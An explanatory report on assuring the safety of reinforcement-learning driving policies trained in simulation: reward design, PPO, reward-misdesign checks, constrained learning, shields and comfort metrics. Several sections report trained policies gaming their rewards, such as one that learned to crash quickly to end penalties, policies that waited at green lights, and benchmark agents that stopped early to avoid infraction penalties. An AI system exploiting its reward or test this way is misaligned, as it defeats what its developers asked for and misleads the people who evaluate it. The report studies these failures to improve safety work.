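# Safety assurance of driving policies trained by reinforcement learning in simulation

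## How driving policies are trained in simulation and what safety assurance requires

A driving policy is a learned function that turns a car's sensor data into steering, throttle and braking, or into a short planned path. Engineers can train one by reinforcement learning in a simulator. The policy drives, a formula scores every moment of the drive, and an algorithm adjusts the policy to raise its scores. The policy makes many mistakes during training, including crashes, but in a simulator they hurt nobody. Safety assurance means showing, with evidence that outsiders can examine, that a system is safe enough for a stated use. This is difficult for a policy trained in simulation because training raises a score computed in the simulator, while assurance has to show that harm on real roads stays below a limit.

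### Policy, reward and return in lane keeping

Lane keeping is a simple task that illustrates how a driving policy works. *Testing Between the Test Cases* (2026) defines success as no part of the vehicle leaving its lane. A centred car therefore has a margin on each side of half the difference between the lane's width and its own, so a car 1.8 m wide in a 3.5 m lane has 0.85 m to spare. The policy may take as input a front camera image, or a few measurements such as speed, distance from the lane centre and the angle between the car and the lane. Many times a second, it outputs a steering command, usually a number between −1 and 1, often with throttle and brake commands. *Assuring the Safety of Reinforcement Learning Components* (Imrie, Stefanakos and colleagues, 2025) formally defines a policy as a mapping from each state to a probability distribution over actions. During training the car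 draws its actions from that distribution, so it tries slightly different steering each time it meets the same bend.

Reward is the score for one time step, and return is the sum of rewards over a drive, usually with later rewards discounted: G = r₀ + γr₁ + γ²r₂ + …, where γ is a little below 1. With γ = 0.99 and 20 steps a second, a reward five seconds away counts about 37% as much as the same reward now. The goal of training is to find the policy with the highest expected return, which is an average over many drives.

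Saleem and Kim (2026), in *CORAL*, publish every constant of such a reward. Their policy drives routes of up to 150 m through a simulated town with no other traffic. In the last stage of training the main terms are these:

| Term | Score at each step | Weight |
|---|---|---|
| Progress | Distance gained along the route ÷ 0.35 m, held between −1 and 1 | 0.75 |
| Route following | 0.6 × alignment with the route + 0.4 × (1 − offset ÷ half the lane width − 0.25 × heading error ÷ 90°) | 1.00 |
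| Speed (labelled "safety") | 1 − difference from a target speed ÷ target speed; the target falls on bends | 0.90 |
| Smoothness | Penalties for sudden changes in steering, throttle or brake | 0.30 |
| Crash | −60, once, and the drive ends | none |

On a straight road, a car in the centre of its lane at the target speed of 6.5 m/s receives a reward of about 2.6 per step. In a 3.5 m lane, drifting half a metre reduces the reward by roughly 0.11, and a car with its wheels touching the line still receives about 2.4. Saleem and Kim enforce the lane boundary by another means, ending the drive when the car stays in the opposite lane for 0.7 seconds.

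Most of the table is reward shaping, meaning extra reward for behaviour that the designer expects to help. The crash penalty depends on an outcome, as do a bonus for arriving and a penalty for running out of time. Designers add shaping because a crash or an arrival happens at most once per drive, so outcome rewards alone would leave hundreds of steps without guidance. The choice of terms is fairly standard. *A Comprehensive Review of Reinforcement Learning for Autonomous Driving* (Delavari, Khanzada and Kwon, 2025) lists collision penalties, speed control and distance from the lane centre among the most frequent, and the lane-keeping policy in *BLIP-FusePPO* (2025) has a centring term of nearly the same form as the one above.

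### One round of training

Saleem and Kim use proximal policy optimisation (PPO), a common algorithm in driving research. In each round, the car first drives for 2,048 steps, about 102 seconds, under a fixed policy, restarting whenever a drive ends. The simulator computes the reward at every step. A second network, the critic, estimates the return from each situation. An action's advantage, A, is the return that followed minus the critic's estimate. If the car steered slightly left and the return was higher than estimated, A is positive.

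The algorithm then adjusts the policy's parameters so that actions with a positive advantage become more probable and the others less so. PPO keeps this change small. Writing ρ for an action's new probability divided by its old one, it maximises the average of

min( ρA, clip(ρ, 1 − ε, 1 + ε) × A ),

with ε = 0.2 here, so the policy gains nothing from making a good action more than 20% likelier in one round. After eight passes over the data the algorithm throws the data away and the adjusted policy drives again. The full training run is 500,000 steps: some 244 rounds, or just under seven hours of simulated driving. Nothing in this loop refers to safety except the numbers in the reward and the rules for ending a drive.

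### Imitation and correction

Imitation learning needs no reward. Engineers record people driving and train the policy to reproduce the recorded actions from the recorded images. In *A Survey of End-to-End Driving*, Tampuu, Matiisen and colleagues (2020) explain that in lane keeping, an expert who always stays near the centre provides no examples of recovering from the edge. When small errors carry the car towards the edge, the policy has little relevant training, and the errors grow. *Imitation Learning for Autonomous Driving in CARLA* (2026) concludes that a low error on recorded data is necessary but not sufficient evidence of driving ability. One remedy for the growing errors is to shift and rotate recorded images as if the car had drifted, and to pair them with the steering that would bring it back. According to Tampuu and colleagues, this has been enough to stop errors accumulating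 in lane keeping.

A more general remedy, known as DAgger, is to let the policy drive and have an expert label the situations it gets into with the correct action. The expert can be a person or a conventional control program with access to the simulator's map. *DriveMLP* (2026) gives a guarantee that, over a drive of T steps, the policy falls short of the expert by at most T times its average error. With plain imitation, the worst-case shortfall grows with the square of T.

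Reinforcement learning shares this advantage, since it also trains on situations that the policy's own actions have led to. Both methods are called on-policy training, but they use different signals. A correction gives the policy the right action, whereas a reward gives it only a score, so the policy has to find better actions itself. It may find manoeuvres that no teacher demonstrated, which may be good or bad. In practice, developers mix imitation with reinforcement learning. *DriveMLP* rewards its policy for staying close to the path that a human driver took. *Post-Training in End-to-End Autonomous Driving* (Yang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) describes a two-stage recipe in which imitation gives the policy basic competence and a later stage, often reinforcement learning, refines it.

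### What the simulator supplies

CARLA, the open-source simulator Saleem and Kim used, runs on a commercial game engine. Everything in it is modelled, including the car's tyre friction and suspension, the camera images, and the traffic in its towns, which is programmed and can respond to the car.

Other simulators start from recordings. The simplest replay logged traffic around the policy's car. The other road users move realistically because they follow their recorded paths, but they don't react to the policy's car. If the policy brakes earlier than the original driver did, the car behind may hit it. *Scaling Self-Play for End-to-End Driving* (2026) uses this lack of reaction deliberately. It trains the policy through self-play, in which copies of the same policy drive the surrounding cars, but some of those cars can be switched to log replay to make the traffic less accommodating.

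Camera recordings also allow engineers to rebuild the scene itself. *3D and 4D World Modeling* (2025) surveys the techniques, chiefly neural radiance fields and Gaussian splatting, which turn a driving log into a three-dimensional scene that software can render from new viewpoints. The images look realistic because they are built from recordings of the real street, but they degrade as cars leave their recorded paths, since the cameras may never have captured the far side of a parked van. *RECAST* (2026) tries to fix this by generating the missing surfaces of each vehicle.

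A world model is a neural network that predicts what the car will sense next given its actions. The policy drives inside these predictions rather than in an explicit scene. Yang and colleagues argue that for training, visual realism matters less than correctly predicting consequences, namely collisions, the reactions of other road users, and broken traffic rules.

### Open-loop and closed-loop evaluation

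In open-loop evaluation, the policy plans from recorded images, and evaluators compare the plan with what the human driver did, typically by the average distance between the two paths. The plan never moves the car, so the next image still comes from the human's recorded drive. In closed-loop evaluation, the policy drives, and each action changes the situation it faces next.

*Testing Between the Test Cases* calculates how far a small steering error can move a car sideways. In its simplified steering model, a car with speed v and wheelbase L has a constant steering error Δδ. After t seconds the car points vΔδt/L away from the lane direction, and after T seconds it has drifted sideways by v²ΔδT²/(2L). From simulated highway laps, the study estimates that such an error lasts T = 1.85 seconds when the policy itself is driving. For a car with a 2.8 m wheelbase at 20 m/s, an error of 0.2 degrees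 is then enough to use up the 0.85 m of spare room, although the same error on a recorded drive would look like excellent agreement with the human driver.

Several benchmarks fall between open-loop and closed-loop testing. In the first version of NAVSIM, a widely used benchmark, the policy plans once from recorded images, and the software follows that plan for a few seconds through traffic that does not react. Yang and colleagues count this as open-loop. The second version adds artificial follow-up images that depend on what the policy did. Bench2Drive runs in CARLA with reactive traffic and is fully closed-loop.

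### What an assurance argument has to carry

Behavioural safety is how safely the car acts in traffic, as distinct from whether its hardware and software work without faults. On-road reliability is the measured rate of collisions, interventions (when a human driver takes control) or other failures per kilometre on real roads under stated conditions. A safety case is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is safe enough for a stated use.

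Imrie and colleagues adapt an established method for building safety cases to components trained by reinforcement learning. Engineers write the safety requirements before they design the reward, and a separate team verifies the finished policy with tests the developers have not seen. The verifiers rely little on the reward, because a policy can score well through unwanted behaviour (reward hacking). They need measures tied to the actual hazards.

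Their worked example is a simulated delivery vehicle. It must reach its goal in at least 60% of missions, spend no more than 20 time steps in hazardous zones, and hit an obstacle in at most 10% of missions. In the developers' 1,000 trials, it reached the goal 60.2% of the time, spent an average of 15.9 steps in the zones and collided in 7.6% of missions. The verifiers got similar results in 500 random trials. They then ran 250 trials that began close to the obstacle, and the vehicle missed two of its three requirements. It reached the goal in only 57.6% of these trials and spent an average of 23.5 steps in the zones. The limit of 20 steps is meant to apply to every mission, so even the averages below 20 in the earlier trials do not show that the vehicle met it.

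That example stays inside one simulator. An argument that starts from simulated reward and ends on a public road has to connect five things:

reward → behaviour in training conditions → behaviour in new simulated conditions → behaviour of the physical car → rate of harm on the road.

A policy learns to drive badly when the reward formula scores bad driving above good driving. In *Computer Vision Navigation for an Autonomous Vehicle Model Using Reinforcement Learning* (2026), the first version of the reward penalised distance from the lane centre and gave nothing for speed, and the policy learned to crash as fast as possible because crashing stopped the penalties. Failures can also be subtler, as when the average return rises because ordinary driving gets quicker while rare crashes become slightly more common.

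A policy that drives well in training may have overfitted to conditions such as one town's bends, one lane width, or traffic that always gives way. If the training environment has no other traffic, as in Saleem and Kim's, a collision-free record covers only walls and kerbs. A physical car also encounters conditions that the simulator left out or got wrong, a mismatch engineers call the sim-to-real gap. Tyres slip differently on wet leaves, low sun washes out lane markings, and a steering motor that responds a tenth of a second late can make the car weave when it should correct smoothly. The simulator therefore needs checking before its results can count as evidence.

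The last step, from how the car behaves to how often people are harmed, depends on much besides the policy, including speed, mileage, the mix of pedestrians and lorries, how other drivers behave and whether a human is ready to take over. Serious harm is also rare per kilometre, so a car can complete a month of tests without incident even if its long-run rate of harm is unacceptable.

How strong each connection between simulated reward and road safety must be depends on the claim. To claim that a new policy is safer than an old one, it is enough that an improvement at each step leads to an improvement at the next. A safety case usually needs an actual rate, or an upper limit on one, and simulated reward can't provide either without a measured link to performance on the road.

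### How common simulation-only evidence is

Most published work does not include tests on a real vehicle. Delavari and colleagues reviewed around 100 peer-reviewed papers on reinforcement learning in CARLA and found that the overwhelming majority stay in simulation, with several explicitly leaving vehicle tests to future work. Their table of evaluation measures lists 54 papers that report reward or return, 35 that report a collision rate, and 18 that report an infraction rate, which can include collisions. Some of those 18 also report a collision rate. The review's sample favors simulation because it covers papers that use a simulator, but Yang and colleagues describe a similar shortage of vehicle tests across the newer systems they survey. Few academic groups have the vehicles, safety drivers and permits that such tests require, and existing results are hard to compare because the cars,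 sensors, scenarios and measures differ.

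## What reward functions say about crashes when worked out on paper

Anyone can check a published reward formula with a calculator before training a policy on it. In Saleem and Kim's reward, for example, the 60-point crash penalty cancels the reward from 23 well-driven steps, which is just over a second of driving, or about 7.5 m of road. The crash also ends the drive, and early in a drive, the reward lost from the rest of the route is larger than the penalty.

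In *Reward (Mis)design for Autonomous Driving*, Knox, Allievi and colleagues (2021) did this kind of arithmetic on reward functions from published research. They collected 19 publications on reinforcement learning for driving, most from leading robotics and machine-learning venues, and studied ten closely, asking the authors for missing details. They applied eight checks. A reward that fails any of the first four is flawed, while failing any of the last four is only a warning.

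| Check | What it looks for | What the review found |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Unsafe shaping | Payment for a manner of driving instead of an outcome | Shaping in 13 of 19 publications |
| 2. Preference order | Two drives that the formula ranks the opposite way from people | 7 of the 9 rewards that allowed the calculation |
| 3. Risk tolerance | The crash rate at which driving and parking score the same | Far too lenient in all 9 |
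| 4. Loopholes | Bad habits in trained policies that raise the return | One mild case, a racing car that keeps to the middle of the track |
| 5. Missing attributes | Outcomes absent from the formula, such as passenger comfort | No count |
| 6. Redundant attributes | Double counting, such as car damage under both collisions and repairs | No count |
| 7. Trial-and-error design | Weights adjusted until the trained policy looks good | All 8 papers whose authors described their process |
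| 8. Incomplete description | Missing reward terms, discount factor, stopping rules or time step | 9 of the 10 papers studied closely |

### Shaping terms

Knox and colleagues were confident that 13 of the 19 publications used reward shaping and that four did not; the other two were arguable. The shaping terms reward the car for overtaking or for keeping its distance from others, or penalise it for leaving the lane centre, changing lanes or turning the wheel. They usually encourage good driving, but exceptions are easy to think of. For example, a penalty for changing lanes discourages the car from moving over to give an erratic pedestrian more room.

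Conflicts between real goals are less troubling than conflicts with a shaping term. Saving fuel conflicts with accelerating out of danger, but if the designer has weighted both correctly, the policy with the highest return balances them correctly. A shaping term has no correct weight in that sense, and optimisation can increase the reward from it while making the driving worse overall.

In 1999, Ng, Harada and Russell proved that a shaping bonus of the form γΦ(s′) − Φ(s) leaves the best policy unchanged. Φ is any score of the car's situation, s is the situation before the step and s′ is the one after it. In lane keeping, Φ could be minus the distance from the lane centre. The car gains by moving towards the centre and loses as much by drifting away. If Φ is zero once the drive has ended, the bonuses over a whole drive add up to an amount that no manoeuvre can change. Eight of the ten closely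 studied papers used shaping, but none separated it from the true reward or discussed such a guarantee.

### A crash halfway compared with a parked car

For the second check, Knox and colleagues compared two hypothetical drives. In one, the car drives well until it crashes halfway to its destination. In the other, it stays parked. Almost anyone would prefer the parked car, but seven of the nine reward functions tested gave the crash the higher return. They left out the tenth because collisions appeared impossible in its task.

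The reward that Dosovitskiy and colleagues published with the CARLA simulator in 2017 is a clear example. It pays 1 point per metre of progress and 0.05 for each km/h of speed gained, and it takes away 2 points for being fully on the pavement or in the other lane. Collision damage, on a scale from 0 to 1, has a weight of 0.00002. On a 1 km route, a car that reaches 60 km/h and is destroyed halfway, after swerving into the other lane, earns

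500 + 3 − 0.00002 − 2 ≈ 501 points.

The parked car's return is 0 and the successful car's is 1,003. Under another of the seven rewards, the parked car's return is about −3,711, compared with 175 for the crash, because the formula repeatedly penalizes the parked car for not moving at the desired speed.

These returns depend on assumptions about route length and speed, which Knox and colleagues list for each paper. One of the seven rewards was for a racing video game, where road-safety standards don't apply. The calculation also leaves out discounting, which most of the papers used in training. More important, all nine rewards score a successful drive above a crash, so a policy still gains by avoiding crashes when doing so gives up little other reward. The check shows how little progress is enough to offset a crash in the reward, but it does not predict that a trained policy will crash often.

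### The indifference point

The other two rewards put the three drives in the right order: crash, then parking, then success. For these, Knox and colleagues calculated how much risk the formula tolerates. Let p be the share of trips that succeed, with the rest crashing halfway. Driving and parking have the same expected return when

G(park) = p × G(success) + (1 − p) × G(crash),

which gives

p = (G(park) − G(crash)) ÷ (G(success) − G(crash)).

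At any higher success rate, driving scores better than parking. To turn p into a distance, note that each crash comes with p/(1 − p) completed trips, plus the half trip that ended in the crash:

km per crash = (p/(1 − p) + 0.5) × route length in km.

One of the two rewards, by Isele and colleagues, is for turning at an intersection, over a path of about 20 m. A crash returns −10.1, waiting until time runs out returns −1, and a successful turn returns 0.8. So p = 9.1 ÷ 10.9 = 0.835, and the indifference point is one crash per 0.11 km. The other reward comes from LeTS-Drive, a system for driving through crowds, and its indifference point is 1.02 km. (The appendix prints a crash return of −515.71 for LeTS-Drive, which is the value for a collision at zero speed. The speed it assumes, 1.35 m/s, gives about −2,342, and only this figure leads to the published 1.02 km.)

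For comparison, Knox and colleagues estimated how far Americans drive per police-reported crash. They took the figure for drivers aged 16 and 17, the age group with the highest crash rate, and assumed that being drunk multiplies the risk by 37. Such a driver would crash roughly once per 2,000 km, about 2,000 times less often than the strictest of the nine rewards would allow. The comparison is rough because a simulator counts every contact, while police reports cover only some, and because driving through crowds or intersections is more dangerous per kilometre than average driving. Neither difference seems likely to explain a factor of 2,000.

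### A ten-kilometre trip

Suppose a reward function gives 1 point per km on a 10 km trip, deducts 10 points for a crash halfway, and gives nothing for parking. A successful trip scores 10 and a crash scores 5 − 10 = −5. Driving and parking then score equally when the probability of success is p = 5 ÷ 15, or one third, which corresponds to (0.5 + 0.5) × 10 = 10 km per crash. With this reward, driving scores better than parking for any car that averages more than 10 km between crashes.

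With a crash penalty of C points, the same steps give a break-even point between driving and parking of exactly C km per crash. A designer who wants driving to score higher than parking only above 1,000,000 km per crash therefore needs a penalty of 1,000,000 points, in a task where a perfect trip scores 10 points.

Training usually compares one way of driving with another, and parking is seldom the alternative that matters. Take two policies under the original penalty of 10:

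| | Cautious policy | Hasty policy |
|---|---|---|
| Trips that end in a crash | 0.1% | 1% |
| Points lost per trip through caution | 1 | 0 |
| Mean return | 0.999 × 10 − 0.001 × 5 − 1 ≈ 8.99 | 0.99 × 10 − 0.01 × 5 = 9.85 |
| Distance per crash | about 10,000 km | about 1,000 km |

The hasty policy has ten times as many crashes as the cautious one but a return about 10% higher, so a training curve would show a change from cautious to hasty as an improvement.

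A penalty above about 106 points would reverse the ranking. Over 1,000 trips, caution reduces the total reward by 1,000 points and prevents nine crashes. That is 111 points per crash prevented, of which a crash halfway through a trip already loses 5 in progress. The penalty needed grows as crashes become rarer. If giving up another point per trip cuts the crash rate from 0.1% to 0.01%, it prevents only nine crashes in 10,000 trips, and the penalty has to exceed 1,100 points to make that worthwhile. A fixed penalty that is large enough early in training can therefore be too small later.

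### The objection that large penalties teach the car not to move

An untrained policy crashes on almost every trip. With a crash penalty of 10, it has to complete one trip in three before driving scores higher than staying parked. With a penalty of 1,000,000, it has to crash less than about once in 100,000 trips. The algorithm will learn that staying parked scores best long before the policy gets that good, and a parked car gathers no experience from which to improve.

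*CaRL* (Jaeger, Dauner and colleagues, 2025) discusses an earlier reward by Lu and colleagues that penalized collisions and leaving the road but did not reward progress. If traffic reacts to the car, the best policy under that reward is to never move. Lu and colleagues' policy learned to drive because it also imitated human drivers, and because its training traffic replayed recordings and so would hit a stationary car.

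Evaluation scores can have the same defect. Version 2.0 of CARLA's public leaderboard multiplied the percentage of the route completed by a factor below 1 for each infraction. Suppose a car has completed 60% of its route without an infraction but would commit two, each with a factor of 0.65, on the rest. It scores 60 if it stops and about 42 if it finishes. *Collision-Aware Vision-Language Learning for End-to-End Driving with Multimodal Infraction Datasets* (2026) reports that agents benefited from stopping early, and that version 2.1 changed the formula to encourage them to complete the route.

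Knox and colleagues answer that the crash penalty can grow during training. The designer first sets the true reward, with a crash penalty that matches the risk people accept on real roads. Training starts with a much smaller penalty and raises it to the true value as the policy improves. Because training ends with the true penalty, the best policy at the end is the best one under the true reward. A good starting policy, for instance one trained by imitation, would also help. Knox and colleagues present no experiments on either idea and leave testing them to future work.

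Increasing the crash penalty also has little effect if crashes are too rare in training. At the speed and step length in Saleem and Kim's study, their training run covers about 160 km. Jaeger and colleagues trained on 300 million steps of a tenth of a second, or about 137,000 km at their policy's average test speed. A policy that crashed once per 1,000,000 km would probably finish either run without crashing, and it cannot learn from a penalty that the simulator never applies, whatever its size. Training therefore has to include many more dangerous situations than ordinary driving does. Jaeger and colleagues tried to place a hazard roughly every 100 m.

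### Simpler rewards

Jaeger and colleagues' own answer is to remove most of the terms. Their policy, CaRL, earns at each step

r = RC × (p₁ × p₂ × …) − T.

RC is the percentage of the route that the car completed during the step, so a whole drive can earn at most 100 points. The factors p lie between 0 and 1 and reduce the reward when the car commits lesser faults. The factor for speeding, for example, falls from 1 at the limit to 0 at 8 km/h above it. Colliding or running a red light ends the drive and subtracts T = 1 point. T has to be small so that, early in training, the policy does not lose points for starting to drive.

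CaRL was compared with Roach, a widely used CARLA policy whose reward adds up terms for matching a desired speed, position and heading. At a red light the desired speed is zero, so a waiting car receives the full reward for speed. Some Roach policies learned to wait at green lights too, until the next red. CaRL's reward avoids this problem because a stationary car receives nothing.

These tests used CARLA's driving score, which runs from 0 to 100 and combines route completion with infractions. With 256 samples per policy update, the policy trained on Roach's reward scored 34 and the one trained on CaRL's scored 21. With 1,024 samples per update, the score with Roach's reward fell to 2, because the car did not drive at all on many routes, while the score with CaRL's rose to 38. Larger updates make it practical to train on far more data, and with 300 million samples CaRL scored 64. It had 0.36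 vehicle collisions on the benchmark's measure, compared with 2.42 for Roach with its original settings. A hand-written planner scored 73 and had 0.18 vehicle collisions, but it received advance information about which hazard was coming. All of these planners received perfect information about their surroundings, and none was tested in a real car.

CaRL therefore shows that a policy can learn to drive in traffic from a simple reward. That reward does not meet Knox and colleagues' second check, because a car that crashes halfway gets 50 − 1 = 49 points and a parked car gets 0. Most of the points lost in a crash are those the car can no longer collect, so a later crash loses fewer points. A crash at 95% of the route loses 6.

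Jaeger and colleagues changed the reward for a second simulator, nuPlan, in a way that happens to correct this. Drives in nuPlan last 15 seconds even if the car finishes its route early, and policies trained on the plain reward drove aggressively and put less emphasis on avoiding collisions. The revised reward gives 60 of the 100 points for getting through the 15 seconds without a serious infraction and 40 for progress. Standing still now earns 60, more than the 30 + 0.4 × 49 = 49.6 for a crash halfway. The tolerance for risk is still enormous, with an indifference point of one crash for every three quarters of a route.

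### Limits on expected crash cost

Constrained reinforcement learning takes crashes out of the reward. A separate cost function C counts them, and the designer sets a limit, κ, on the expected total:

maximise J_R(π) subject to J_C(π) ≤ κ,

where J_R(π) is the expected return of policy π and J_C(π) is its expected cost, summed over the drive with the same kind of discounting. *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026), a textbook, has an exercise that brings out the difference. One policy has a return of 90 and a cost of 12, another a return of 70 and a cost of 5, and the limit is 8. Ordinary reinforcement learning picks the policy with 90, and the constraint rules it out. In the ten-kilometre example, a limit of 0.5% crashes per trip would exclude the hasty policy however high its return. The designer can state the safety requirement as a crash rate and does not have to guess which penalty would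 produce it.

The usual method, according to *Safety Reinforced Model Predictive Control (SRMPC)* (2025), introduces a multiplier λ ≥ 0 and trains the policy to maximise

J_R(π) − λ × (J_C(π) − κ).

The algorithm raises λ while the cost is above the limit and lowers it when the cost falls below. λ therefore acts as a crash penalty that adjusts to the policy's current skill, much as Knox and colleagues proposed. The policy can break the limit many times before λ settles, which is tolerable in a simulator.

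*Learning Safe Autonomous Driving Policies Using Predictive Safety Representations* (Keswani and Bhattacharyya, 2025) tested five constrained algorithms in a simulator that rebuilds scenes from recorded traffic. Each collision or departure from the road cost 2 points. On 1,000 scenes from the Waymo Open Motion Dataset, a version of PPO with a multiplier had a mean cost of 2.03 and reached its destination 81% of the time. Giving it a second network's prediction of how soon a violation would occur lowered the cost to 1.54 and raised the success rate to 90%. Replaying the human drivers' paths produced a cost of 0.16. On nuPlan scenes, the same addition lowered the cost from 1.57 to 1.15, but the success rate fell from 72% to 66%. The paper does not state the value of κ, so it is unclear from these costs whether any policy met its limit.

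Even when a policy meets the limit, the guarantee covers only its average cost. In the Waymo test the standard deviation of the cost was about 8, four times the mean, so a minority of scenes accounted for much of the total cost. Discounting weakens the guarantee further. With γ = 0.99 and ten steps a second, a crash 30 seconds into a drive adds only 5% of its cost to J_C. The average is also taken over the training traffic. The PPO version without the extra network had a cost of 3.49 on the Waymo scenes when trained on nuPlan, compared with 2.03 when trained on Waymo data. And 1,000 test trips are far too few to show whether a policy meets a limit as low as one crash per 1,000,000 km.

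### Shields

A shield is software that checks each action just before the car carries it out and replaces it if it looks unsafe. Where a constraint limits the average over many drives, a shield is meant to work at every step. *A Risk-Sensitive and Uncertainty-Aware Decision-Making and Control Framework* (2026) sets out a common version, the safety layer. If the policy proposes action μ, the layer carries out the action a that minimises

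½|a − μ|² subject to g·a + c ≤ d.

Here c is the present safety cost, d is the limit, and g is a neural network's estimate of how much each part of the action, such as steering or braking, will add to the cost. If the predicted cost of the proposed action is within the limit, the car carries it out unchanged. Otherwise the layer makes the smallest correction that brings the predicted cost down to d.

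The chosen action provably meets the predicted limit if any available action does, but the car's safety depends on how accurate the prediction is and how far ahead it extends. Suppose the cost is the distance from the lane centre one step later. A car at 20 m/s that points 2 degrees towards the line moves 3.5 cm sideways in a twentieth of a second, and one degree of steering changes that by about 3 mm. By the time the predicted position crosses the limit, no reasonable steering can keep the car within it. *Hamilton-Jacobi Reachability-Based Safe Reinforcement Learning for Emergency Collision Avoidance* (2026) therefore uses a forward-looking cost based on a learned estimate of which states of motion are safe, but applies it as a training constraint rather than as a shield.

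Another remedy is to limit how quickly the car may use up its margin. If it may lose at most a fifth of its margin per step, a car 0.5 m from the line must be at least 0.4 m away one step later. The car can approach the line ever more slowly but never reach it, as long as the model of the car is right and some action always satisfies the rule.

Distelzweig, Janjoš and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Self-Play and Scale*, tested a looser arrangement that also checks a learned policy's actions. A rule-based planner normally drives. When it finds no acceptable path, the software simulates several of a PPO policy's preferred actions for one second and uses the one with the best result. On 1,000 randomly chosen scenes, the combination scored 65.8 out of 100, against 58.8 for the PPO policy alone and 63.7 for the planner alone. A scene scores zero if the car causes a collision, leaves the road or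 misses its goal. On 1,000 scenes with heavy interaction, in traffic driven by a PPO policy, the combination had no advantage (59.4 against 59.5). The check assumes that other cars hold their speed, so if the car in front brakes at 6 m/s², after one second it is 3 m closer than the software predicted.

### Rewards published in 2025 and 2026

Shaping is still common. The reward in *SceneFactory* (2026), a driving simulator, has six shaping terms, and *Pictura* (2026), which trains camera-based policies by self-play, sums eleven terms, including one for the lane centre. *Scaling Self-Play for End-to-End Driving* has terms for lane offset and heading. Even CaRL's simple reward has a factor that falls from 1 on the centre line to 0 on the lane marking. Jaeger and colleagues kept it because the policy ignored lanes without it.

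Crash penalties also remain small relative to the rewards for progress. In *SceneFactory*, reaching the goal earns 45 points and the heavier of two collision penalties is 10. Counting only these amounts, a policy that crashes four times for every arrival still has a positive score. In *What Emerges and What Breaks in Self-Play Driving*, Sisask et al. (2026) award 0.25 points per waypoint and deduct C × (1 + 0.1v) for hitting another vehicle at v metres per second. They draw C at random between 0 and 1 for each car to vary the simulated drivers, and the policy receives the value as an input. An engineer can therefore choose a cautious setting after training, but only within that range. At the most cautious setting (C = 1), a car that crashes at 10 m/s loses 2 points, the value of eight waypoints, plus whatever it would have earned afterwards.

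Abouelazm, Michel and Zöllner (2024), in *A Review of Reward Functions for Reinforcement Learning*, added two criticisms to those of Knox and colleagues. Many reward functions penalize a scrape as much as hitting a pedestrian at speed, and most add safety to progress and comfort without giving it priority. The first criticism applies to CaRL's reward, since T is 1 whatever the car hits. Sisask et al. take speed into account, but their penalty for a crash at 20 m/s is only 1.5 times that for one at 10 m/s, although the car has four times the kinetic energy. To give safety priority, Abouelazm and colleagues suggest ranking the rules of driving by importance, so that no amount of progress can make up for a collision. They also looked for a systematic way to validate reward functions and found only Knox and colleagues' checks, which people have to apply by hand.

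Researchers also still fit rewards to the test, sometimes openly. Jaeger and colleagues trained a second nuPlan policy on a reward that copied the weights of the nuPlan score, and with twice the training data it gained about 2.5 points. In preliminary CARLA experiments, the same reward made driving worse because a stationary car could collect the points for comfort, legal speed and distance from others. They advise against using this reward in general.

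Reporting has improved in at least some recent work. Jaeger and colleagues, for example, give their full reward together with the stopping rules, discount factor and time step. Knox and colleagues had to write to the researchers for such details on nine papers out of ten.

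## Smoothness and comfort measures and their relation to safety

A reward function that ranks drives correctly by outcome can still produce a jerky ride, because terms for lane position, progress and crashes don't measure how abruptly the car steers or brakes. Researchers therefore often report comfort measures alongside collision rates. A smooth ride is desirable in itself, but it is an unreliable measure of safety, even though it looks like a sign of competent driving. A car can crash without any sudden movement, and it sometimes has to brake or swerve hard to avoid a collision.

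### The measures and their limits

Most comfort measures describe the car's motion. Longitudinal acceleration is the rate at which the car gains or loses speed. Lateral acceleration, which passengers feel as a sideways push, equals v²/R at speed v in a bend of radius R. Jerk is the rate at which acceleration changes, in m/s³. Passengers can brace against steady braking, but they don't have time to brace when jerk is high. Yaw rate is how fast the car turns about its vertical axis, and yaw acceleration is how fast the yaw rate changes.

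Other measures describe the commands. Steering rate is how fast the angle of the front wheels changes. For policies that choose from a short list of actions, such as "change lane left" or "accelerate", Chen, Tang and colleagues (2021), in *Addressing Action Oscillations through Learning Policy Inertia*, use the share of steps on which the action switches:

ξ = steps on which the action differs from the previous one ÷ all steps.

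The switching share does not reflect the size of a change, so easing off the brake slightly counts as much as going from full throttle to full braking. It is of little use for continuous steering, where the command changes slightly at almost every step.

The most widely used comfort limits come from the nuPlan simulator. According to its documentation, Motional's *nuplan-devkit*, the developers set them by examining recordings of expert drivers. A drive counts as comfortable only if it stays within all seven limits throughout. NAVSIM uses the same limits, and the Autoware Foundation, which maintains open-source driving software, uses them in its tool for analysing planned paths. The limits describe the range of ordinary expert driving and were not derived from injury or crash data.

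In both benchmarks, comfort counts for much less than collisions. Dauner, Hallgarten and colleagues (2024), in *Supplementary Material for NAVSIM*, give the weights, which make the score

no collision × on the road × (5 × time to collision + 5 × progress + 2 × comfort) ÷ 12.

Each term lies between 0 and 1. The score drops to zero if the policy is at fault in a collision with a vehicle or pedestrian, or if it leaves the drivable area, while discomfort lowers the score by at most a sixth.

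The international standard ISO 2631 describes how to measure vibration. Engineers record the acceleration that reaches a passenger, weight each frequency by how sensitive people are to it, and average over time. Its comfort method covers frequencies from 0.5 Hz up, so it suits a rough road better than a single hard stop. ISO 22179, for adaptive cruise control, sets a braking limit of 3.5 to 5 m/s² and a braking jerk limit of 2.5 to 5 m/s³, depending on speed. These limits are close to nuPlan's, but the standard gives no empirical grounds for them.

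### A car that weaves about its line

Suppose a car travels at 15 m/s and weaves about its line with amplitude A = 0.1 m and frequency f, so its lateral offset is y = A sin(2πft). Its peak lateral acceleration is then A(2πf)², and its peak lateral jerk is A(2πf)³. Dividing these by the speed gives the approximate peak yaw rate and yaw acceleration.

| Peak value | Weaving at 1 Hz | Weaving at 0.2 Hz | nuPlan limit |
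|---|---|---|---|
| Longitudinal acceleration (m/s²) | 0 | 0 | −4.05 to 2.40 |
| Longitudinal jerk (m/s³) | 0 | 0 | 4.13 |
| Lateral acceleration (m/s²) | 3.9 | 0.16 | 4.89 |
| Total jerk (m/s³) | 25 | 0.20 | 8.37 |
| Yaw rate (rad/s) | 0.26 | 0.011 | 0.95 |
| Yaw acceleration (rad/s²) | 1.7 | 0.013 | 1.93 |

Passengers would barely notice the slow weave but would find the fast one hard to bear. Yet over a whole number of cycles, both cars spend the same share of time at each distance from the line, and their average distance from it is 6.4 cm. A reward that depends only on lane position therefore gives them the same mean score.

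The fast weave exceeds only one of the seven limits, total jerk. Below about 0.7 Hz, the weave exceeds none, so nuPlan would classify a car as comfortable even if it swung from side to side every second and a half, with a lateral acceleration of up to 1.9 m/s².

### Why reinforcement learning produces jerky control

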